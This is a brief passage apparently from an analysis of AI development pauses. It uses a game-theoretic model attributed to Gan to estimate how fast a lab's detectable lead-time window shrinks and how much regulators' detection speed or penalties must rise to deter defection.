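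The window would still shrink for labs, perhaps faster than for countries, because leading labs are often closer to each other. For two equal rivals, when a nine-month lead is decisive, Gan puts the window at 9 months at the start of a pause, 5.1 after a year and 2.7 after two. If a lab had the same payoffs as the countries in the game, the longest mean detection delay that would deter it would fall from about 23 months to 13 and then to 7. Over those two years, a regulator would have to become about three times as fast at detection or raise the penalties.
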